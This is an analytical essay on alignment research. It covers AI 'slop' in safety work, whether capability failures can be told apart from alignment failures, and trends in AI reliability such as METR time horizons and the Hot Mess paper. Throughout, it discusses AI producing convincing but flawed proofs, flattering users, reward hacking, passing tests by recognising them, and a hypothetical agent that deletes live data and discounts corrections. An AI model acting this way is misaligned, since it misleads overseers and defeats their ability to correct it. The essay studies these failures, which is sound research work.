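As Dewey expected, the field has since moved towards systems that learn from human text and feedback, but this shift doesn't show how harmful a small mistake in their design could be. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path to Artificial Intelligence Safety*, Rice and Manheim (2022) still described MIRI's approach as one of the most controversial and ambitious in AI safety.

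### Slop in alignment research

In a more recent version of the argument, the safety researcher John Wentworth imagines a company that builds an AI capable of greatly speeding up research. The company's alignment team asks the AI how to align a superintelligence, and it returns *slop*, work that looks sound at first glance but is wrong. The team's experience is with weaker systems, and it can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives. The team concludes that it has solved the problem, and the company lets the AI improve itself. Wentworth thinks this is a more likely route to disaster than an AI that schemes against its developers.

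Abram Demski found the scenario plausible in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), partly because of his own attempts to use AI for mathematical research. When he asked for a proof, he often got one that looked plausible but assumed what it was supposed to prove. Newer models were better overall, but their bad proofs took him longer to catch. When they couldn't give an answer that was both convincing and correct, they seemed to give a convincing one.

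A better AI can be more dangerous to rely on if its mistakes are harder to spot. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team reviews 1,000 alignment plans from a weak AI, and 900 of them are flawed. The flaws are easy to see, so the team accepts only nine of the flawed plans, along with the 100 sound ones. About 8 per cent of the accepted plans are then flawed. A better AI produces only 500 flawed plans out of 1,000, but they are more convincing, and the team accepts 200 of them along with the 500 sound ones. Now about 29 per cent of the accepted plans are flawed, even though the AI's work is better on average.

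Demski therefore wants AI to become more *coherent*. Among other things, it should use what it knows wherever it is relevant, correct its mistakes instead of defending them, and recognise the limits of its knowledge. He doubts that larger models trained in the current way will become coherent, and would rather study why the failures happen and design methods that avoid them. Capabilities researchers want many of the same improvements, so he thinks their interests partly converge with those of safety researchers. Safety researchers might then have reason to publish work that they would otherwise keep secret because it makes AI more capable.

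Demski illustrates this with a hypothetical technique that makes a language model apply its knowledge consistently. In one version, its inventors keep it secret. Two years later, a new model persuades people to adopt inadequate safety measures, and humans are extinct soon afterwards. In the other version, the inventors publish the technique and developers adopt it. AI advances faster, but models assess safety plans realistically instead of arguing convincingly for bad ones. Demski admits that the technique is unrealistically good.

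### Whether reducing slop just speeds everything up

One commenter asked what would stop people from using less sloppy models to speed up capabilities research as much as safety research. If both go faster, safety research is no closer to catching up, and the world has less time to react. Confident people can also find plenty of reasons to race ahead without convincing slop.

Demski conceded that the work would almost certainly improve capabilities. He answered with an analogy about a reckless teenager who keeps running near a cliff. Magic sneakers would make the teenager faster but would also improve the teenager's reactions, eyesight and judgement. The teenager might then go over the edge sooner, or might stop just short of it. Demski would hand over the sneakers if the aim is to raise the chance that the teenager reaches adulthood, rather than to delay a fall. He assumes that AI companies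 will race ahead in any case.

The analogy works only if the sneakers improve judgement enough to make up for the speed. Another participant defended Demski's idea by suggesting a trade that brings useful safety capabilities forward by three days and dangerous ones by one. A critic thought the ratio was one to one, because AI needs the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly in order to become dangerous. At that ratio, the critic said, alignment researchers could get the same benefit by hibernating for six months while AI improved.

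The same critic argued that slop is just what a weak AI produces. If its ideas about alignment sound good but don't work, the critic saw no reason to expect its ideas about improving itself to work either. The critic added that if AI can't solve alignment, people may build superintelligence anyway, whether the AI gives them slop or admits that it doesn't know.

Demski replied that a company can quickly test whether a change makes a model better at its current tasks, and discard the changes that don't, but nobody can quickly test what a change will do after several more generations of AI. So a sloppy AI might be good at making short-term improvements and bad at foreseeing their long-term effects. Demski compared the AI's abilities to a cliff. The AI does well on everything people can easily test, so they assume it will also do well just beyond that, where its ability suddenly drops.

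This is a good answer to the claim that a sloppy AI couldn't improve itself, but a weaker one to the claim about timing. The critic pointed out that developers will have to solve the same problem on the way to superintelligence, whatever safety researchers do. Solving it early helps only if something else then delays superintelligence, giving people time to use the better AI for safety. A shortage of computing power might do this, though the critic doubted it. Demski also accepted that his position depends on companies listening when an AI says it doesn't know whether a plan is safe. He agreed that if they would ignore it, sharing almost any insight into capabilities with them would be a bad idea.

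### How well AI does research

AI doesn't need to be a good independent researcher to help build its successors. Demski argued in 2025 that a weak form of self-improvement had already begun, because language models could speed up work on the next generation. Developers used them to help train other models, and he assumed that programmers at AI companies also used them to write code. He expected the trend to intensify.

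For his own research, he found the models of the time useful only as a sounding board. They could discuss well-established mathematics fluently, but they failed when he asked for something a little creative. He also thought people easily overestimate how fast AI is improving, because they judge it by shallow tests and aren't experts in most of the fields they ask about.

Demski once watched a developer try a tool that was supposed to build a whole application from a single prompt. It seemed like magic on a few simple examples, but within hours the developer lost most of the excitement and concluded that the tool worked well mainly on the kinds of examples people try first. Demski expects later tools to impress people for days or weeks, and he worries about flaws that people notice only after months or years.

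The developer could quickly find the tool's limits by asking it for harder applications and seeing whether they worked, but a team that asks an AI how to align a superintelligence has no comparable test.

These are one researcher's impressions, and models have improved a great deal since. But in METR's June 2026 tests, Claude Mythos 5 still showed uneven abilities. It solved some very hard software tasks but chose poorly what to measure in open-ended research. This gives some support to Demski's reply about self-improvement. An AI with those strengths can help a company build stronger AI before it can do original research reliably, so capabilities could still advance ahead of alignment.

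### Why a proof is easier to trust than an alignment plan

In mathematics, people don't have to rely on whether an AI's proof looks convincing. Demski said that if a proof became too subtle for him to judge, he could ask the model for a version that software could check, and count it as a failure if the model couldn't provide one.

Proof-checking software checks that every step of a proof follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. If one step assumes the conclusion, the check fails, however convincing the argument looks. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the theorem they gave the software is the one they care about, but they don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

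Nobody knows what theorem to give proof-checking software for an alignment plan. Demski notes that researchers still lack a good formal account of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of AI safety. Kosoy's approach might eventually provide a theorem. Software could then check the proof, but not whether the theorem's assumptions hold in the real world. Even a long record of correct proofs would therefore be weak evidence that people can safely act on an AI's alignment research.

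Experiments can fill part of the gap. An engineer who doubts the server agent's clean-up script can run it on a copy of the server first. An alignment team can test a plan on its current AI, but the plan may work there and fail on a much more capable system.

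## The view that the line between capability and alignment is the wrong one

When Abram Demski asked AI models for proofs they couldn't find, they often gave him convincing but wrong ones. The same wrong proof could result from a capability failure, if the models were trying to prove the theorem and failed, or from an alignment failure, if training had rewarded answers that people find convincing and the models were competently producing them.

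Most arguments about whether safety research should cover capability failures assume that people can tell them apart from alignment failures. Some critics doubt that anyone can, at least from behaviour alone. Others accept the distinction but think it is a poor guide to what researchers should work on, and would draw the line elsewhere.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied AI that tries to work out what people want by watching what they do. They describe an agent by two things. Its reward function R scores every action in every situation, and its planner p turns those scores into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, along with its biases and false beliefs. An observer sees only the resulting policy π, which is what the agent does in each situation,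 and has to find a p and an R for which

p(R) = π.

However, any behaviour is consistent with any goal R, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that goal. This is easy to prove, since one such planner produces that behaviour whatever goal it is given.

Suppose a server agent decides what to do with files based on their names, and engineers record what it does with three files. The table shows its choices and how they would score under three possible goals.

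| What the agent finds | What it does | Goal R: delete / keep | Goal −R: delete / keep | No goal: delete / keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An old copy with a clear name | Deletes it | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| The live database with a clear name | Keeps it | 0 / 1 | 0 / −1 | 0 / 0 |
| The live database, named like an old copy | Deletes it | 1 / 0 | −1 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

A perfect planner with goal R makes exactly these choices, because it always picks the option that scores higher on its goal. A perfectly perverse planner with goal −R makes them too, because it always picks the option that scores lower on its goal. So does a planner with no goal that follows a fixed list: delete, keep, delete. If the agent is a perfect planner, it wanted to delete the disguised database, and the loss was an alignment failure. If it is a perverse planner, it wanted the opposite of everything it did.

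The engineers would probably prefer a fourth explanation, in which the agent wants to protect live data and is misled by names. But that explanation also has a mirror image, in which the agent wants to destroy live data and always chooses the action it believes will serve that goal worst.

Watching the agent for longer doesn't help, because the problem remains even when the observer already knows what the agent would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

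Choosing the simplest explanation would not reliably pick out the sensible one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a goal. The three odd explanations in the table are very simple by this measure, because each needs only a description of the behaviour and a line or two of code. The mirror image of the sensible explanation is about as short as the original, since it adds little more than two minus signs.

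The sensible explanation is probably longer than the odd ones, because it has to specify which mistakes the agent makes and how large they are. For example, seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human goals would have to include that. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer but don't prove it, and their argument is about humans. An AI whose only fault is to trust file names might have a short and sensible explanation, but even then simplicity would not rule out the mirror image.

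Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*. The engineers, for instance, assume that nobody built an agent that fails at everything it wants.

### What retraining and rephrasing can reveal

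One reader of Mikulik's note on two-dimensional robustness asked why anyone would use two axes if nobody can divide behaviour into a goal and a way of planning. Lawrence Chan replied that the division fails only without additional assumptions, and that people "have additional information all the time". Chan thought it was going too far to describe a robot that can't find a good plan as skilfully pursuing whatever it ended up doing, though such a description is always possible. Researchers can often guess which kind of failure they are looking at by retraining the model a little or changing the prompt.

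OpenAI used a test like this on Codex, an early model for writing code. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), a model is misaligned if it produces B when the user wants A, although it is

- capable of producing A, and
- capable of telling whether the user wants A or B.

"Capable" includes hidden abilities that a better prompt or a little extra training can bring out. *Goal Misgeneralization* similarly counts a model as capable of a task if developers can tune it to do the task much faster than they could teach the task from scratch.

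The researchers gave Codex 158 programming problems, each after three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than when the examples were correct, and this gap was wider for larger models. Instructing it to write correct code helped only a little. Codex could clearly do better, so the researchers concluded that it was misaligned and was continuing the text in the same style instead of trying to help.

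The evidence for the second condition was thinner, because the Codex paper assumed without testing that the model could easily learn to recognise the instruction. The buggy examples might also have confused the model, which would be a capability failure, but the paper judged this unlikely to matter much because Codex had seen plenty of similar bugs in training.

The engineer with the deleted database could run the same kind of test on a copy of the server:

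1. **Ask.** The engineer restores the agent to its state before the deletion and asks which database is live. If it names the wrong one, it probably lacked the knowledge.
2. **Rephrase.** The engineer repeats the original request and adds that live data must survive. If the agent now spares the live database without any new information about the server, it could have done so before.
3. **Inform.** The engineer gives the agent a correct map of the server and repeats the original request without the addition. The mistaken agent leaves the live database alone, but the agent that wants disk space deletes it sooner.

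This would settle many but not all cases. The question in the first step might prompt the agent to look up something it would otherwise have ignored. The agent then meets both of OpenAI's conditions for misalignment, although most people would call it careless. The results of extra training are also ambiguous, because a hundred examples might either bring out an existing ability or create a new one. An agent that recognises the test can also give whatever answer makes it look good.

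The test is hard to apply to some failures because nobody is sure what the system was doing. A tiny change to a photograph of a panda can make an image classifier mislabel it. One reader of Mikulik's note offered this as a pure capability failure, and another asked why the classifier had not failed at its objective of labelling pandas correctly. Classifiers rely partly on faint patterns that people can't see but that predict the label in training. One could say the classifier is bad at recognising pandas, or good at following those patterns. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* also describes such cases as hard to disentangle.

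A wrong goal can also make a system incompetent. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) says this happens often enough in practice to make capability and alignment failures hard to distinguish. An agent whose only goal is to free disk space might delete the software it runs on and crash halfway through. The review adds that a system with such a badly wrong goal is unlikely to reach customers.

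Researchers can also classify failures without considering their causes. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, uses "misalignment" for any visible breakdown that the developer had to correct. It separates agents that botched an explicit instruction from agents that misjudged what the developer meant. This is a sensible way to count complaints, but the mistaken server agent and the one seeking disk space could easily fall into the same category.

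The cause of a failure still matters for choosing a fix. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that when a system gets better at predicting the results of its actions, it usually makes fewer accidental mistakes but also plans better towards a wrong goal if it has one.

### Being wrong about what somebody wants

Under Christiano's definition, an AI that buys apples for somebody who prefers oranges is still aligned if it is only mistaken about what they want. Vanessa Kosoy asked how to distinguish that kind of mistake from optimising for something unrelated. Her example was an AI that infers people's goals from their behaviour, the kind Armstrong and Mindermann studied. If its assumptions about how people behave are bad enough, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it while still trying to do what the user wants.

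Suppose the server agent has watched engineers hurriedly empty disks before every audit, and concludes that they value free space above everything else. It deletes the live database as a favour, and an engineer restores the data and complains. If the agent is trying to help, the complaint should change its mind, because it has a reason to keep learning what its user cares about. An agent that simply wants disk space has no such reason, so the way an agent responds to correction can show whether it had a mistaken belief or a fixed goal.

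But the agent may also have learned that engineers restore files out of nervousness and are later glad the files are gone. Then it treats every complaint as nervousness and keeps deleting. It still means well, in a sense, but engineers can no longer tell it apart from the agent that wants disk space by correcting it. Kosoy concluded that intent alignment seems to depend on how people interpret an algorithm and not only on the algorithm itself. In practice, the distinction becomes much less useful once correction stops working.

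### Ngo's worst cases and inner workings

In *Defining alignment research* (2024), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argues that "alignment" and "capability" are useful words for describing AI systems but bad labels for research. The effects of research are hard to predict, and much of it advances both alignment and capability. For instance, tools that show what happens inside a network can also help developers improve its performance. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are most likely, and so about which effects are good.

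Ngo would instead ask whether research aims to prevent rare, worst-case misbehaviour or to improve average performance, and whether it tries to explain a system's internal reasoning, only describe its behaviour, or simply make the system work. Making models larger is at one extreme, and *agent foundations*, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and decide, is at the other. Ngo calls work near the first extreme capabilities research and work near the second alignment research. A great deal falls in between.

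On this view, alignment research can include many capability failures, if researchers study them in the right way. Counting how often agents delete the wrong database, and training them to do it less, is close to ordinary engineering. The work is much closer to alignment research if it investigates how the network represents the fact that a database is live, and why it sometimes fails to use that information. Ngo compares worst-case work to computer security, which takes different skills from other programming and rarely gets done unless it is some team's main job.

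A reviewer of *Defining alignment research* agreed with the general direction but objected that "average" is unclear without specifying what the average is over. A failure that is rare in one setting may be common in another, and it may have a systematic cause. The reviewer preferred to distinguish fragile methods from robust ones. Fragile methods are good enough when people can tolerate failures and repair the system after each one, but robust methods are necessary when people can't tolerate even one failure.

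This seems better for deciding about capability failures because it depends on how much damage the first error would do. A company with good backups, for example, can use a fragile method on its server agent. The reviewer also wanted research on the human side, since people are often confused about what they want, and Ngo's two questions don't cover that.

### Gao's competition for resources

People sometimes argue that safety is a special case of capability, so work on capability is automatically good for safety. In *the special case fallacy*, Leo Gao replies that going to the moon is a special case of getting far from the earth, and climbing a ladder gets you further from the earth, but building ladders is not a good way to reach the moon.

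Gao also makes the stronger claim that average and worst-case performance compete for a network's resources. His example is *superposition*, in which a network stores more concepts than it has separate room for by letting them overlap. Suppose a network has room for 1,000 separate concepts and stores 5,000. Usually only a few are active at once, so the overlaps do little harm, and the extra concepts improve average performance. But an attacker can look for an input on which the overlaps add up to a wrong answer. Storing fewer concepts would make the network less vulnerable to such attacks but worse on average.

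If Gao is right, safety researchers should work on the failures whose prevention somewhat reduces ordinary performance, and leave the ones that disappear as average performance improves. Companies are likely to neglect the first kind, because fixing them would make the product slightly worse for most customers.

Experiments with models that classify text, such as spam filters, partially support this. According to *does robustness improve with scale*, size alone did not make models much harder to fool. Larger models benefited more than small ones from training against attacks, so perhaps a large enough network has room for both. Gao describes superposition as an intuition, and the conflict may be weaker in some systems than in others.

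One critic thought Gao was making needlessly fine distinctions. The critic's simpler objection to the special-case argument was that a more capable system can pursue bad goals as well as good ones, so it also needs steering. But steering doesn't help when a well-meaning system makes a terrible mistake, a case Gao's argument also covers. Another respondent said that alignment research should currently look far more like capabilities research, but admitted that this view was very unpopular.

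### Hendrycks's three parts of truthfulness

Dan Hendrycks, who wants safety researchers to improve safety relative to general capability, doesn't put all errors in one category. In his exchange with Christiano, he divided truthfulness into three goals:

- **Accuracy** means having correct beliefs about the world.
- **Calibration** means reporting beliefs with the right confidence. Of the answers a calibrated model gives with 90 per cent confidence, about 90 per cent are right.
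- **Honesty** means reporting beliefs as the model represents them internally.

Hendrycks counts accuracy as a capability goal and the other two as safety goals. Suppose the server agent believes that a database is an old copy, but is only 55 per cent sure. If it tells the engineer this before deleting anything, the engineer can check, and the company loses nothing even though the agent's own knowledge hasn't improved. So under Hendrycks's criterion, safety research covers the agent's failure to report its uncertainty but not its ignorance about the database.

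For other failures, he would decide by measurement. Training an image classifier to resist attacks makes it less accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, so he counts that training as safety work. If it ever became the best way to raise ordinary accuracy, he would expect capabilities researchers to take it up in large numbers, and would tell safety researchers to work on something else.

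Ren and colleagues, including Hendrycks, made several such measurements in the conference version of their study, which compared 22 chat models. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, had an 83 per cent correlation with general capability. Resistance to flattering the user had a correlation of −73 per cent, so more capable models tended to flatter more. For resistance to attacks, the correlation depended on the test. It was between 58 and 75 per cent on three tests, but on a test of harmful requests, more capable models generally did no better. Ren and colleagues would give priority to problems with low correlations. But they warn that general progress may not completely solve a problem with a high correlation, so some safety work on it may still be worthwhile.

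Christiano applied his commercial objection to honesty too, because confident false statements keep companies from using AI. Jha and colleagues note that people who fear an AI takeover may oppose efforts to reduce *hallucination*, in which a model makes things up, because these efforts make systems more competent. Jha and colleagues suggest measuring how much such fixes improve a model's ability to scheme, which is an open question. Hendrycks's distinction answers part of the worry, since a model can make fewer false claims by admitting more often that it doesn't know.

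### Chu's work that advances both

Eric Chu sees little point in separating capabilities research from alignment research. In *Capabilities ∩ alignment research*, he argues that money, competition and the appeal of visible results make capabilities research inevitable, or at least hard to slow. He therefore encourages work that advances both. Alignment researchers who work closely with the newest models gain useful skills, and their results are more likely to end up in products. Capabilities researchers get a less crowded field, and some alignment work lets them launch products they otherwise couldn't.

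Chu's definition of alignment work includes making AI reliable, so it covers most capability failures. His list of topics includes factual accuracy, resistance to attacks, following instructions and the supervision of superhuman models. The failures most likely to be left out are those that wouldn't improve any product if fixed. Chu doesn't say they should be ignored, but the incentives he describes don't apply to them.

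Jha and colleagues accept that some projects serve several aims at once, such as filtering harmful material out of training data. But they found no good argument in the published literature that the aims are broadly complementary, and they give examples of conflict. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which were built to reason better, hallucinated more on one of the company's tests than an earlier model had. Gao and Hendrycks would also dispute one item on Chu's list. In their view, training against attacks usually makes a network less capable, so at least some of that work would trade capability for safety.

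### A false citation, a Go blunder and a flawed proof

The four proposals differ most clearly in how they treat the same errors, such as these three. A language model invents a court case when a lawyer asks it for a precedent. KataGo lets a weak opponent capture a large ring of stones. An AI gives a safety team a proof that a training method is safe, but one step of the proof assumes the conclusion.

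| | False citation | Go blunder | Flawed alignment proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ngo** | In if researchers study why the model invents cases, out if they only lower the rate | Partly in | In |
| **Gao** | Mostly out | In | In if such flaws are rare, out if the AI is just bad at proofs |
| **Hendrycks** | Ignorance of the law out, false confidence in | In | Better reasoning out, admitting doubt in |
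| **Chu** | In | Doubtful | In |

False citations are common and customers notice them, so better average performance should remove many of them. Models vary widely in how often they guess when they don't know an answer, which suggests that developers can already reduce false confidence. A false citation may be an alignment failure rather than a capability failure. If the model stops inventing cases when the lawyer adds "only cite cases you are sure of", it was already able to avoid inventing them, and it would probably count as misaligned under OpenAI's test for Codex.

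The Go blunder is nearly the opposite case, because fixing it would hardly change how KataGo plays ordinary games. That makes it a good safety problem by Gao's and Hendrycks's criteria but a poor fit for Chu, who wants work that also improves capabilities. Ngo counts resistance to attacks as a worst-case problem, but classes most work on it as engineering because the best defences are "fairly hacky and unprincipled". Studying how KataGo's network represents a ring would fit his criterion better than another round of training against attackers.

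The flawed proof could do the most harm, and it is also the hardest case for Hendrycks to divide between capabilities and safety researchers. He would leave better mathematical reasoning to the former and have the latter teach the AI to report its uncertainty. But if 30 per cent of its proofs are wrong, the AI could label every proof "70 per cent likely to be correct" and be perfectly calibrated, and the team still wouldn't know which ones to reject. To give the sound proofs 99 per cent and the flawed ones 5 per cent, the AI would have to detect the step that assumes the conclusion, which takes better mathematical reasoning.

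## Whether capability failures disappear as AI improves

An AI that could find the step where its own proof assumes the conclusion would presumably stop handing flawed proofs to a safety team. Perhaps researchers only have to wait for better AI, as Lawrence Chan's comment about scale suggests. But the idea that capability failures go away as AI improves could mean at least three things:

- **Errors on a fixed task become rarer.** Next year's server agent clears the same kind of disk and is less likely to delete the live database.
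- **Errors on the hardest tasks people assign become rarer.** Next year the company has the agent move all its data to a new hosting provider, and this goes wrong less often than disk clean-ups do now.
- **The worst errors become rarer.** Whatever its average record, the agent is less likely to destroy something the company can't replace.

There is very good evidence that errors on a fixed task become rarer as AI improves. But people give better agents longer and harder jobs, so agents could keep failing at the hardest ones just as often. Researchers can also measure a large improvement in average performance without learning anything about errors so rare that no test has caught one.

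### Why longer jobs can cancel out better reliability

Suppose a job takes 1,000 steps, and the agent gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time. If a single wrong step ruins the job, the chance that the whole job succeeds is

0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%.

More generally, if p is the chance of an error at each step and n is the number of steps,

chance of success = (1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn).

When the error rate per step, p, is small, the chance of success over n steps depends almost entirely on p × n, the expected number of errors in the job. If engineers halve the error rate and the company doubles the number of steps, the chance of success barely changes.

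| Error rate per step | Steps in the job | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1,000 | 61% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 2,000 | 37% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 4,000 | 14% |

An agent that becomes half as likely to fail at each step will do clearly better on the same 1,000-step job, but it will fail more often than before if the company makes the job four times as long.

This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. If the agent instead notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 becomes an effective rate of 1 in 10,000, and the chance of finishing a 1,000-step job rises from 37 to about 90 per cent. An agent can often repair its own code by running it, seeing it fail and trying again, but it can't restore a deleted database that has no backup.

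### How fast the tasks are getting longer

METR measures how long a task AI models can handle. It pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. Then it gives the same tasks to a model. The model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The model itself usually works several times faster than a person.

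According to METR (2026), the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), found that it now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

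This is strong evidence that errors on a fixed task become rarer. It can't show that errors on the hardest tasks become rarer, because METR sets the failure rate at one half and then finds the task length that produces it. The step arithmetic illustrates the difference. If every hour of human work carries the same risk of failure, a model with a horizon of h hours succeeds on a task of t hours with probability 0.5^(t/h).

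| Model's 50% time horizon | 4-hour task | 27-hour task | 1,860-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 6% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 27 hours | 90% | 50% | Almost 0% |
| 1,860 hours | 99.9% | 99% | 50% |

These percentages are illustrative, not METR's results. No model has a horizon of 1,860 hours, which is roughly a year of full-time work, but one would reach it in about 22 months if the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months. That model would almost never fail at a job that today's best models fail half the time. Its owners would probably try it on year-long projects, and half of those would fail.

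Real failures are less evenly spread than the formula assumes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a GPT-5 agent with a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally makes six attempts at each task. If every attempt were an independent coin toss, only about 3 per cent of the tasks would have the same result all six times.

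Many failures happen because the model can't do something, rather than by chance. A long job made up of familiar steps may therefore be safer than compounding an average error rate over every step would imply. But if a job includes a step the model doesn't understand, trying again won't help.

METR's time horizon trend seems fairly robust. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. The horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

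Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If anything, this makes the later growth more impressive.

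### Tasks that nobody can mark automatically

METR's main tasks are self-contained and software can mark them, but the work people give to agents is messier. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running trained models).

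The gap is wider when people need agents to succeed more than half the time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared OpenAI's and Google's internal data with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. At 80 per cent success, the estimated horizons for matching models were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the companies' internal jobs may have been impossible, which would exaggerate the gap. Staff probably also give harder jobs to better agents. The internal figures would then be a poor measure of how fast agents improve, though still a good one of how often they fail at the work they are given.

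METR has added tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these errors may become rarer too. But training by reward works best where software can check the answer, so errors will probably decline more slowly where answers are hard to check. Alignment research is hard to check, and so are many of the jobs in which a mistake could go unnoticed.

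### Whether models fail the same way twice

Safety researchers need to know how likely testing is to reveal a model's failures, as well as how often it fails. An agent that always confuses the same two databases will probably do so in testing, but one that confuses them in one attempt out of 50 has about a 55 per cent chance of passing 30 tests in a row.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how the mix of consistent and inconsistent errors changes as models grow and tasks get harder. They gave a model the same question many times and used a standard formula from statistics:

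error = bias² + variance.

*Bias* is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely its individual answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between attempts and not from a consistent wrong answer:

error-incoherence = variance / error.

Suppose a disk holds 10 GB of junk, and three agents each estimate the amount four times.

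| Estimates (GB) | Average | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14, 14, 14, 14 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 0% |
| 10, 14, 14, 18 | 14 | 16 | 8 | 24 | 33% |
| 6, 14, 6, 14 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 16 | 100% |

The agent that always answers 14 and the one that switches between 6 and 14 have the same total error, but the first has the lowest possible error-incoherence and the second has the highest.

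Multiple-choice answers have no numerical average, so Hägele and colleagues used the probabilities that the model gave to each option. If y is the right answer, f is the model's set of probabilities on one attempt, f̄ is a kind of average of f over all attempts, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are (the Kullback–Leibler divergence), then

error = D(y ‖ f̄) + average of D(f̄ ‖ f).

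The first term on the right corresponds to bias² and the second to variance. Two other ways of splitting the error gave similar results.

The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 family in sizes up to 32 billion parameters, all current when the research took place in the summer of 2025. They answered difficult science questions from the GPQA test, general-knowledge questions from the MMLU test, and questions about AI safety, such as how they would respond to being disconnected. They also tried to repair real software in SWE-bench, where the researchers recorded which automatic tests each attempt passed. The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question.

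Their clearest finding is that error-incoherence rose with the amount of reasoning. A model's errors were much less consistent on the questions it reasoned about for longer. In SWE-bench, error-incoherence also rose with the number of actions.

Harder questions take more reasoning, so difficulty could explain why longer reasoning is less consistent. The researchers therefore also compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than usual with those that used less. The longer attempts were still less consistent, though about equally accurate. This is better evidence that long reasoning causes inconsistency, but it isn't proof. For some questions, a short argument may support only one or two plausible answers while a long one can support any of them, in which case the inconsistency would come from the question rather than the model.

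Larger reasoning budgets, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues suspect that models with a larger budget do more to find and correct their mistakes.

Averaging several attempts worked better. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, while bias stayed the same. For example, if bias² is 4 and variance is 16, averaging 16 attempts reduces the variance to 1 and the total error from 20 to 5. But a company can't average 16 attempts when an agent is acting on its live server.

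Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, and their accuracy improved fastest on the hardest questions. Their remaining errors became more consistent on easy questions, but error-incoherence stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. In a survey, separate groups of people ranked AI models, animals, people and organisations by intelligence and by coherence. Those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent, though this is evidence about people's impressions more than about AI.

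### From a share of error to a research agenda

*The Hot Mess of AI* bases priorities for alignment research on these results. It argues that future AI may sometimes cause "industrial accidents" but is less likely to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Hägele and colleagues' blog post gives the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

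The paper mainly recommends relatively more work on wrongly specified goals and on *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing what its developers wanted. Its ethics statement also suggests paying more attention to accidents.

Bias combines two gaps, one between what the model does and what training rewarded, and one between what training rewarded and what the developers meant. Hägele and colleagues expect variance and the first gap to shrink towards zero as models become more capable. If the developers rewarded the wrong thing, the second gap remains and eventually accounts for most of the error. They don't think scale alone will make errors consistent, but they do expect random errors to become smaller.

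RobertM objected in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026) that error-incoherence measures only the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the amount of error. A model with a variance of one thousandth and a bias of one millionth would have an error-incoherence of almost 100 per cent, though it would rarely be wrong. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question would score zero. These scores would not help anyone judge which of the two models could successfully work against its developers.

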